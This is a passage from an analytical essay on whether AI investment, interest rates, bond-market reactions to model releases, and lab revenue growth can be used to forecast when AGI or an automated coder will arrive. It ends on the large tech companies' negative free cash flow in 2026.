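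This argument is good if AI fails at those modest uses, but much weaker if AI does them well and competition keeps prices low. A forecaster should therefore first check whether customers are still using AI.

The sceptics' other worry, which is harder to answer, is that believers in early AGI will explain a crash away, or move their dates back by a year or two each time a prediction fails. The distinction between kinds of crash could easily become such an excuse. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down beforehand what fall in use, or what slowdown in capability, would change their minds. A crash may also slow AI down, not just reveal its weaknesses. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, notes that earlier busts reduced research funding as well as commercial investment, so the crash itself may have caused part of the long wait after the 1980s.

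## Can the scale of investment be read as a forecast?

A crash would show that investors had lowered their expectations of AI. While companies are still building, the size of their orders gives some idea of how high those expectations are. Economists call this method revealed preference, inferring what people believe from what they pay for. Sarma and colleagues count AI investment among the more informative inputs to a forecast, because investors are well informed and have money at stake.

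Suppose a chip loses a quarter of its value each year and investors want a 15 per cent return. A company will buy the chip only if it expects to earn at least 40 cents a year, after running costs, for every dollar the chip cost. It puts its first chips to the most profitable uses, so later chips earn less, and it stops buying when the next one would earn less than 40 cents per dollar. If the company then nearly triples its number of chips and still expects the last one to earn 40 cents, it must believe that something has raised what chips can earn.

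### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter built this reasoning into a model of the American economy with two sectors, AI and everything else. In each sector, output is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3),

where K is capital (equipment and buildings) and z is productivity, which here includes the contribution of workers. In any year there is a probability p that productivity in the AI sector jumps, multiplying by a factor J. The other sector never jumps. Companies have to order equipment a year before they use it, so they decide how much to buy without knowing whether a jump is coming.

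The amount of capital they want is

K* = z × [Ω / (3 × (r + d))]^(3/2), with Ω = 1 − p + p × J^(2/3),

where r is the return investors require and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. Desired capital rises in proportion to productivity, because if z doubles, companies can double their equipment and the last chip still earns as much as before. It also rises with the chance of another jump, since companies want the chips already in place if one comes. With J at 2.7, raising p from zero to one half increases desired capital by 78 per cent before productivity has changed at all.

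To find J, Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year in which $155 billion of capex only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter wears out each year, the five companies then owned $620 billion of it. Their capex from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. The model assumes that one jump happened before 2024 and that nobody yet expected another. Companies therefore raise their stock to J times $620 billion in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. In billions of dollars,

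155 + 620 × (J − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × J = 2,452,

which gives J = 2.69. Companies would be right to spend this much if AI productivity had risen about 2.7-fold.

This factor is sensitive to the inputs. The factor would be 2.4 if capex in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, and 2.3 if equipment lasted six years instead of four. The $155 billion also includes warehouses and offices. If half of it was unrelated to AI, and that half stayed constant, the factor would be 4.4.

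### From one jump to 58 points of growth

In the model, the AI sector starts at 3.1 per cent of output, so a 2.7-fold increase adds about 5 per cent to GDP. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The table shows the results once companies have adjusted their equipment.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | AI share of output | Extra GDP growth by 2030, points | Later AI capex, $ billions a year |
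|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4 | 441 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7 | 1,186 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2 | 3,192 |

The paper's introduction gives about 40 points for the top case, but its results table gives 58, which the arithmetic supports. Three jumps multiply the AI sector's output by 19.5, so a sector that began at 3.1 per cent of GDP would add about 57 points. The probability-weighted average of the three scenarios is 26 points.

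Even the moderate figure is about eight times Acemoglu's ten-year estimate, though he was measuring productivity and not GDP. The figure depends heavily on Wachter and Wachter's assumption that a third of the AI sector's income goes to the owners of capital, as in the wider economy. The true share may be higher, because data centres employ few people for their cost. If it were two-thirds, the same investment would imply only about 2.6 points of extra growth, because each dollar earned by a chip would come with less income for anyone else. The doubt about warehouses hardly matters for GDP, because a larger jump would then apply to a smaller sector.

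For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the chance of a jump from share prices. Dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1 per cent of share prices in May 2026. If investors want a return of 8 per cent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 per cent a year. Wachter and Wachter use a 4 per cent annual chance of a 2.7-fold jump because it gives the same average growth. This is the weakest step in the paper, because it applies a growth rate inferred from 500 companies, mostly outside the AI industry, to the AI sector alone.

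### What the investment figures can say about AGI

Only the first jump comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 per cent for the later ones because that figure expresses the greatest uncertainty. They support this choice by citing the wide spread of AGI forecasts, including those on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. A forecaster who moved her date for AGI closer because of the 20 or 58 points would partly be using AGI forecasts to support an AGI forecast.

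The first jump, in which the industry grows from 3 to 8 per cent of the economy, requires much less than the AGI that Cahn thought the coming decade's plans would need. For comparison, Wachter and Wachter treated Amodei's predicted "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. To produce that much, the AI sector would have to grow to about 22 times its projected size at the end of 2027. That would take roughly three further jumps, one more than in the singularity scenario.

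In the model, companies that were sure of Amodei's prediction would want about 22 times as much equipment too. Actual companies are buying far less than that, but this is weak evidence that they doubt him, because chip factories and power companies couldn't supply that much at any price.

The calculation also assumes that companies expect their last dollar of investment to break even. If they expect to do better, they must believe in a larger jump. If they are too optimistic, they may believe in a jump that never happened. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this, and write that if the boom fails to materialise, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history. The 2.7 is therefore an estimate of what managers believe about the earning power of AI equipment, and its accuracy as a forecast depends on their judgement.

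### A small chance of a very large prize

Heavy spending is also compatible with thinking that AGI is unlikely. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on data centres. Without AGI they will earn back $80 billion in today's money, a loss of $20 billion. If AGI arrives, the company's share of the profits will be worth $2 trillion. With a probability q of AGI, the investment breaks even when

80 × (1 − q) + 2,000 × q = 100,

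so q is about 1 per cent. A board that put the chance at 5 per cent would expect a profit of $76 billion, even though it also expected to lose money 19 times out of 20. If the prize were only $500 billion, the break-even probability would rise to nearly 5 per cent. An outsider who sees the $100 billion being spent can't tell whether the board believes in a likely small prize or an unlikely large one.

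The 2.7 has the same problem. Wachter and Wachter assume the jump has already happened, but their formula for desired capital gives the same stock of equipment if no jump has happened and companies think one might come within a year. The table shows how likely companies would have to think it is.

| Size of the possible jump | Chance that justifies the same equipment |
|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 100% |
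| 5-fold | 49% |
| 10-fold | 26% |
| 100-fold | 4.5% |

A hundredfold jump would eventually quadruple GDP, so it is a reasonable proxy for AGI. The spending through 2027 is therefore consistent with a company being certain of a good business, or with it seeing a 4.5 per cent chance of something like AGI within a year. Most companies probably believe some mixture of the two, since revenue from existing products is already growing quickly.

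### Rivals and other people's money

Fear of a rival can justify the investment even if the board sees no chance of AGI. Suppose the company in the example would lose $30 billion of its existing profits by staying out, because users of its search engine would move to a competitor's chatbot. It would then build the data centres even at a loss of $20 billion, because that is the smaller loss.

Competition can also make an industry spend more than it could ever earn back. Suppose five companies each spend $100 billion competing for a $300 billion prize that only one can win. If each thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, each expects to receive $120 billion, so the spending looks worthwhile to each. But together they have spent $500 billion to win $300 billion, and the chances they assumed add up to 200 per cent. Wachter and Wachter raise this objection themselves, citing a 1980 paper by Partha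 Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes everything.

They respond by repeating the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied jump is large even for a company that ignores its rivals. However, a company that plans to take customers from its rivals would also buy a lot of equipment, even if it didn't believe that AI had become more productive. Oracle, the smallest of the four that sell cloud computing, has the highest factor, as one would expect if part of its spending is a bid for market share.

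Managers are also spending mostly other people's money. A chief executive who fails to build AGI when competitors do may be remembered only for that, while one who overspends along with everyone else can blame the market. This gives managers a reason to invest more than their shareholders would like.

Capex could also understate what companies expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter point out that managers may avoid risk or prefer a quiet life, and that a monopolist may hold back capacity to keep prices high. But these motives seem less important at present, when five companies are competing to build the same thing and several have borrowed to do it.

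### The argument from interest rates

Government bonds avoid some of these problems. Bond buyers are not competing to build AGI, and AGI would affect the value of money in the future whichever company built it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected that AI would soon either raise world economic growth above 30 per cent a year or cause human extinction.

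Both outcomes give people less reason to save. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years gains little from putting money aside now, and someone who expects to be dead gains nothing. Lenders then have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate = ρ + m + γ × g,

where ρ measures how impatient people are, m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and growth is 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. If everyone were sure of 30 per cent growth, it would be 31 per cent.

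Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices because AGI could push shares up or down. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing.

They also looked at past data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This evidence is suggestive at best, because such bonds have existed for only a few decades and the 20-year periods overlap. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results.

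Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online essay in January 2023. They observed that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong.

Low rates rule out less than this suggests. At a real rate of 3 per cent, a bond that will pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years costs $41 today. If investors saw a 20 per cent chance that AI would by then have made everyone either extremely rich or dead, so that the $100 would be worth almost nothing to them, they would pay 20 per cent less, about $33. The bond's yearly return would rise only to 3.8 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would raise it to 5.4 per cent and a 90 per cent chance to about 11 per cent. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not nearly certain of transformative AI within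 30 years, but a 20 per cent chance would be hard to notice among everything else that moves interest rates.

Uncertainty can also keep expectations of growth from showing up in interest rates. In the version of Wachter and Wachter's model with moderately cautious investors, the real rate rises only from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent, even if AI comes to make up the whole economy. Investors expect to be richer, which pushes the rate up, but they also know that the next jump may not come, so they save as a precaution.

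Real interest rates have risen since the essay appeared. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds was roughly 1.5 per cent in January 2023, and Wachter and Wachter put it at 2.7 per cent in May 2026. If AI caused the whole increase, investors would have gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it about a 30 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years. Government borrowing and central bank policy probably account for much of the rise, so 30 per cent is closer to an upper limit. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

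### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

One way to separate AI's effect on bond yields from other influences is to look at yields around the dates when laboratories release new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) originally did this for 15 releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

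Bond yields fell around AI model releases, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest a rise if the releases were good news about AI. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then classed each release as good news about AI progress if the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier around that date, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 good-news releases but changed little around the 13 bad-news releases.

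To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured how yields moved around them. For all releases together, the fall was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days either side (p = 0.04 after correcting for the many bonds tested), but not over 30 days (p = 0.13). For good-news releases, it was significant over both windows. A second test, which makes no assumption about how laboratories time their releases, gave weaker results. More than half of the releases were in 2025, and many of the windows overlap, so the 30 releases provide less evidence than 30 independent events would. Still, the result kept the same direction when they removed any three releases or controlled for other economic news.

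An effect this large is hard to explain by expected growth alone. In a simple model, each release would have had to lower investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Investors would have had to conclude from three years of rapid AI progress that the economy would barely grow. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), noticed a similar puzzle in the first version of the study, whose estimates implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had left long-term yields 1.5 points lower than they would otherwise have been.

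### Why good news about AI might lower rates

Economists have since proposed several ways faster AI progress could reduce yields without reducing growth. Perhaps the most natural is that the gains will go mainly to people who own shares in AI companies. Workers who fear for their wages would save more, and if they put those savings in safe bonds, yields would fall even as the economy grows. Wealthy shareholders also tend to save a large part of any gain, which has a similar effect.

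Economic models differ, though, on whether advanced AI would raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modelled an economy in which each household's control over AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise steeply. A year later, Maresca published a model in which AGI could lower interest rates because the people who buy bonds are not the ones who gain from AI.

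Another explanation is that growth makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points, if markets fully priced it in. Wachter and Wachter estimate a similar but far smaller effect, with two points of extra growth lowering yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points. If fears of default were easing, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price around the releases.

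Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the original theory, on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gave people more of what they already buy, they would soon value extra money less. But if AI produced new things that people badly wanted, such as cures for ageing, they might save more now to afford them later.

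Economists don't agree on whether news of faster AI progress should raise or lower interest rates. Until they do, neither the rise in real rates since 2023 nor the falls around model releases should much change a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### Have bond investors thought about AGI?

Prices contain information about AGI only if the people who set them have considered it. Some large investors have at least considered AI. PIMCO, one of the world's biggest bond managers, discusses Andrews and Farboodi's findings in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* and concludes that AI may lower rates in the medium term even if it eventually raises growth. But an investor who expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth may not have thought about 30 per cent growth or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi use "transformative AI" for any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, which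 need not be AGI.

If most investors were ignoring AGI, Chow and colleagues' theory implies that those who expected it soon could in principle profit by borrowing for 30 years at today's rates, or by betting that long-term bonds would fall. They would make money once other investors came to agree with them, but that could take many years, and they would have to cover any losses until then. If AGI arrived before bond prices adjusted, the winnings might be worth little to investors if AGI had already made them extremely rich, and nothing if it had killed them. Few professional investors would want to stake much on such a trade, so bond prices could fail to reflect the prospect of AGI for a long time.

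## Can revenue growth be extrapolated to general intelligence?

AI companies' revenue, unlike bond prices, comes from customers who have tried the product. Some forecasters therefore extrapolate its growth to a level they think only extremely capable AI could earn.

### From $105 billion to the world economy

The simplest extrapolation uses the combined revenue of the two leading laboratories. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an opinion piece for Epoch AI's newsletter, puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it was $105 billion. Revenue grew about threefold in 2024 and more than fourfold in 2025, and was on course to grow more than sevenfold in 2026.

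If revenue multiplies by g each year, the time it takes to grow from R₀ to a target R* is

years = ln(R*/R₀) / ln(g).

The world economy is worth about $120 trillion a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026). If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would match that figure in 6.4 years. The whole generative AI market, which was approaching $200 billion, would take 5.8 years at the same rate. You and Bye estimate about six years, but they call the calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They conclude only that either growth must slow within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy by then.

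Growth normally slows as a company gets bigger. If the two laboratories' combined annual revenue tripled in the first year, doubled in the second, rose by half in the third and then grew by 25 per cent a year, it would reach $1.8 trillion after six years, or 1.5 per cent of today's world economy. This is roughly the path You and Bye describe for technology companies as they mature.

So far, though, predictions of a slowdown have been wrong. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* assumed revenue would triple each year, which would have taken the two companies from $30 billion to $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had passed $90 billion by August.

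Growth appeared to slow later in the year. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, then took about four months to nearly double again. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion in the second, which implies a doubling time of about ten weeks. The second-quarter figure is equivalent to $46 billion a year, and the run rate was above $65 billion by the end of July, which implies a doubling time of four or five months. By November, Patel and Christiano were discussing why AI revenue growth was slowing. Even with a doubling time of five months, however, revenue would grow more than fivefold in a year.

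### The AI Futures Project's revenue method

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, links revenue to model capabilities rather than to dates. It uses revenue to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, a coding AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than give it up. An Automated Coder need not be AGI, but the group expects it to speed up research toward AGI.

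Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added the revenue method to the group's model in August. They fitted the leading AI developer's run-rate revenue as an exponential function of its ECI score, and found that revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points. Each forecaster then guesses what the leading developer will be earning when an Automated Coder first exists. The curve converts that revenue into an ECI score, and the rest of the model, which simulates the growth of effective compute, estimates when a developer will reach it. The curve has the form

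R = R₀ × g^((E − E₀)/15),

where R is revenue, E is the ECI score, R₀ and E₀ are today's values, and g is the growth in revenue per 15 points. The group put the leading score in August at 161. Starting from $65 billion, with g at 10, a company would earn $500 billion at a score of about 174 and $2 trillion at about 183.

Linking revenue to ECI lets the forecast account for events that change the pace of AI progress. ECI was rising by about 15 points a year. If a shortage of data centres halved that rate, forecast revenue growth would drop from tenfold to about 3.2-fold a year, and the wait would double. If AI sped up research, the wait would shrink.

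With ECI rising 15 points a year, the fitted curve implies that revenue will grow tenfold a year, but the AI Futures Project expects growth to slow soon and uses a median of five- to sevenfold. The lower figure seems sensible, but it means that the most important number in the method is based on judgement rather than measurement.

Even the measured tenfold increase may be too high for a leading company. It matches Anthropic's record, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI only in 2026. OpenAI led in 2025, and subtracting Anthropic's revenue from You and Bye's totals suggests that OpenAI's revenue grew less than fourfold that year, from about $5.5 billion to $21 billion, while ECI probably rose by about 15 points. Tracking the leader's revenue across the switch from OpenAI to Anthropic also overstates growth, because Anthropic reports sales through cloud platforms gross and OpenAI reports them net.

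### How much the growth rate matters

The table shows how many years a company earning $65 billion would need to reach three illustrative thresholds for an Automated Coder, assuming constant growth.

| Yearly growth | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 2-fold | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.3 |

The choice of threshold matters more when growth is slow. Raising it from $500 billion to $2 trillion delays the projected date by 0.8 years if revenue grows sixfold a year, and by two years if revenue doubles each year. Cutting annual growth from sixfold to twofold adds 1.8 years at the lower threshold and 3 years at the higher one.

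The threshold would have to be wrong by a factor of about 40 to have as large an effect as the growth rate. It could be. A laboratory might build an Automated Coder and keep it for its own research, while its revenue still came from weaker models. Or it might earn trillions from office work while its coding agents still needed human engineers for a few difficult jobs.

Revenue is unlikely to keep growing at a constant rate. If it grew sixfold in the first year, threefold in the second and twofold each year after that, it would reach $500 billion in 1.2 years and $2 trillion in 2.8. The slowdown delays reaching $2 trillion much more than reaching $500 billion, because most of it comes after the company has passed $500 billion.

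### Coding speed-up

The AI Futures Project gives most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. If an engineer does in one day what used to take two, the speed-up is 2. The part that grows is the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If that part doubles every D months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

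months = D × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)],

where U is the speed-up now and U* is the speed-up an Automated Coder would give.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a 2x speed-up today, a 20x speed-up for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

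The threshold is easier to set for speed-up than for revenue. In a simple case where AI does part of an engineer's work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, a speed-up of 20 means that AI does 95 per cent of the work. Raising the threshold to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. A doubling time of ten months instead of five delays it to early 2030.

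The present speed-up is also uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2029 if the speed-up today is 1.2, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

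Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 and assumed each line was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with him. GitHub data gathered by Demirer and colleagues also give reason for caution, because the developers they studied wrote far more extra code than they released.

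The doubling time is based mostly on two Anthropic surveys, taken about seven months apart, which gave speed-ups of 1.25x and 4x. Taken literally, these figures imply that the gain above 1x doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

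The surveys are also hard to compare. The first figure is the median among a group chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean. If heavy users gained more than their colleagues, the first figure was too high for the company as a whole, and the true growth was faster. But growth was slower than the surveys suggest if staff gave higher estimates in the second one because they had become more enthusiastic about AI. That is hard to dismiss, because programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

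### Time horizon

The group's original method extends METR's time horizons until they reach the length of task an Automated Coder should be able to complete, though nobody knows what that length is. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years of human work to one, at an 80 per cent success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, his median estimate at the time, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

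Whether each doubling takes as long as the last matters even more. Suppose an Automated Coder is ten doublings away and the next doubling will take four months. At a constant pace, the wait is 40 months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the wait falls to 26 months, and if each takes 10 per cent more, it rises to 64. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the parameter for this in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

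A long horizon on METR's tasks may also overstate what a model can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same criticism of forecasts that use ECI to project time horizons. Revenue is a better measure in this respect because customers pay for help with their actual work, however messy. But the revenue method still relies on ECI to estimate when a company will reach the threshold, so the problem partly remains.

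### How much the agreement is worth

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed "independently", since he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results.

The measurements do come from different sources: customers' payments, engineers' survey answers and models' scores on METR's tasks. They could have disagreed badly, for example if revenue had been flat while time horizons doubled every four months.

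But all three methods share much of the process that turns their measurements into dates. In the full model, each method helps set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, and a shared projection of effective compute then gives the date. If that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early and will still agree. The same people also chose the inputs for every method, knowing roughly when they expected an Automated Coder to arrive. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results. Lifland did see the results of the simple speed-up model before he set his inputs for that method.

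Shared errors greatly reduce the value of agreement. If each method's typical error is s years and the errors have a correlation of c, the typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + 2c)/3).

If three methods are each typically off by two years and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 1.2 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still off by about 1.9 years, so the second and third methods barely improve the estimate. The 0.8 is a guess, but the true correlation is unlikely to be close to zero.

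The forecasters had the same three methods, but their final median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

The model did badly on an early test. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used new METR estimates to infer that AI was making AI progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. METR's estimates are uncertain, and if the model was wrong, it was because it predicted too little progress. Even so, the result was a large surprise, given that the model's methods had seemed to confirm each other. The new methods listed in the update extrapolate research ability, speed-up and the share of work that Anthropic has automated, but not revenue.

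### Better models or more customers

Revenue can grow because models improve or because more people use existing ones. You and Bye call the first cause "progress" and the second "diffusion". Growth from diffusion must slow once most potential customers have adopted the product, while growth from progress can last as long as the models keep improving.

Wider adoption of AI may still add a large amount of revenue on its own. You and Bye argue that if benchmark scores keep rising and the two laboratories' combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models never improve after that. If they are right, a company could pass the $500 billion threshold in the table without having built an Automated Coder.

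Diffusion usually follows an S-curve, in which sales grow slowly, then quickly, then level off. The early part looks just like exponential growth. Suppose sales rise from $30 billion to $107 billion in eight months, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales did in 2026. On an S-curve that levels off at $300 billion, they would reach $221 billion after another eight months and $280 billion eight months after that. On an exponential curve, they would reach $383 billion and then almost $1.4 trillion. A forecaster in August 2026 who looked only at the first two totals could not have known which curve sales were following.

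A long period of revenue growth may consist of several S-curves, each starting as the last one levels off. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised it to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have started another curve around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to You and Bye. Agents that can manage large projects, or do office work outside programming, might start the next one.

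On this account, extrapolating revenue assumes that developers will always release a new product in time to sustain growth, which is an assumption about AI capability. Past revenue can show that developers have done this before, but not how many more such products current methods will yield.

It would help to know how much of the growth comes from progress in the models and how much from diffusion. Higher spending by existing customers is weaker evidence of diffusion than sales to new ones, but it doesn't prove progress. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose twentyfold in nine months. Better models probably caused some of that increase, but developers also had time to learn what the tool was good for. Sales of a single unchanged model would be more informative, because any growth would have to come from something other than progress. However,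 laboratories replace their models too often to provide a long record of such sales.

### Prices and computing power

Even when customers use AI more because it has improved, revenue may not rise in proportion. If competition halves the price of a task and customers buy three times as many tasks, revenue rises by only 50%. If rivals sold AGI at close to cost, AI revenue might still not approach the size of the world economy long after AGI had arrived, so a forecaster who used that threshold could date its arrival too late.

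According to Fortune, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its potential market is worth more than $30 trillion a year. This estimate is what a company could theoretically earn if it captured the entire market. It does little to settle how much AI could earn, because it is not a sales forecast or an estimate of what a given level of capability would earn.

Revenue also depends on how a laboratory divides its computing between customers and research. The AI Futures Project lists this division and the profit margin on serving customers among the factors its fitted curve leaves out. Suppose a laboratory triples its computing in a year but cuts the share that serves customers from 50 to 20 per cent. Its capacity for customers grows by only a fifth, and so does its revenue if it earns the same amount per unit of computing. If it had kept the share at 50 per cent, revenue could have tripled.

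A laboratory that believed it was close to AGI would have good reason to make that cut, because research might then be worth more to it than sales. Its revenue growth would slow as AGI came nearer, so the revenue method would wrongly predict a later date. The slower growth of late 2026 could come from such a shift, from a shortage of computing, or from customers who already have all the coding agents they want. A shortage of computing or a lack of new demand could be a reason to expect AGI later, but a shift towards research would not. We can't tell from revenue figures alone which of these is the cause.

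## What happens to the forecasts if spending slows?

Revenue from today's models helps pay for the compute used to build the next ones. If the new models are better, they bring in more revenue, and investors lend against the expected income. Most forecasts of early AGI assume that this cycle will continue for at least several more years.

The cycle of AI spending and returns could break at any step. Customers might stop raising their spending, or lenders might refuse to cover the difference between what AI companies earn and what they want to spend. Chips and electricity might arrive late. Extra compute might improve models less than it used to, or competition might keep companies from charging more for better models.

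A laboratory's compute depends on its spending multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. For example, a laboratory that triples its spending every year, on chips that deliver 40 per cent more computation per dollar each year, multiplies its compute by 4.2 a year. If its revenue only doubles and it cannot borrow, its compute grows 2.8-fold. Borrowing would let it keep the old pace for a while, so credit matters most when revenue growth slows, as it seems to have done in late 2026.

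### Spending more than the business brings in

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together generated $542.9 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, 29 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a Reuters analysis relayed in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Their capex doubled to $556.9 billion, so their combined free cash flow fell from $143.5 billion to minus $14 billion.

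The table gives third-quarter figures for four of the companies, from Finance.ua and a Chinese-language report, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Companies define capex differently, and Microsoft's figure includes some leases.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billions | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 |

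Some of the outflow went to things other than new data centres, as Alphabet also built up a stock of its own AI chips for sale and paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine. Amazon (2026) reported that it ended up $42.4 billion short over twelve months, even though its operating cash flow rose 29 per cent to $168.3 billion.

The companies have already used their easiest source of extra money by cutting share buybacks 83 per cent, to $13.6 billion. Stopping the remaining buybacks and all $37 billion of dividends would have covered only 9 per cent of their capital spending.

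If operating cash flow grew by another 29 per cent and capex doubled again, the deficit over the same nine months of 2027 would be about $410 billion. If capex were limited to that cash flow, it could grow by only 26 per cent. Current plans lie between the two. 王 reports that the credit-rating agency S&P Global expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June, plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

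### Borrowing

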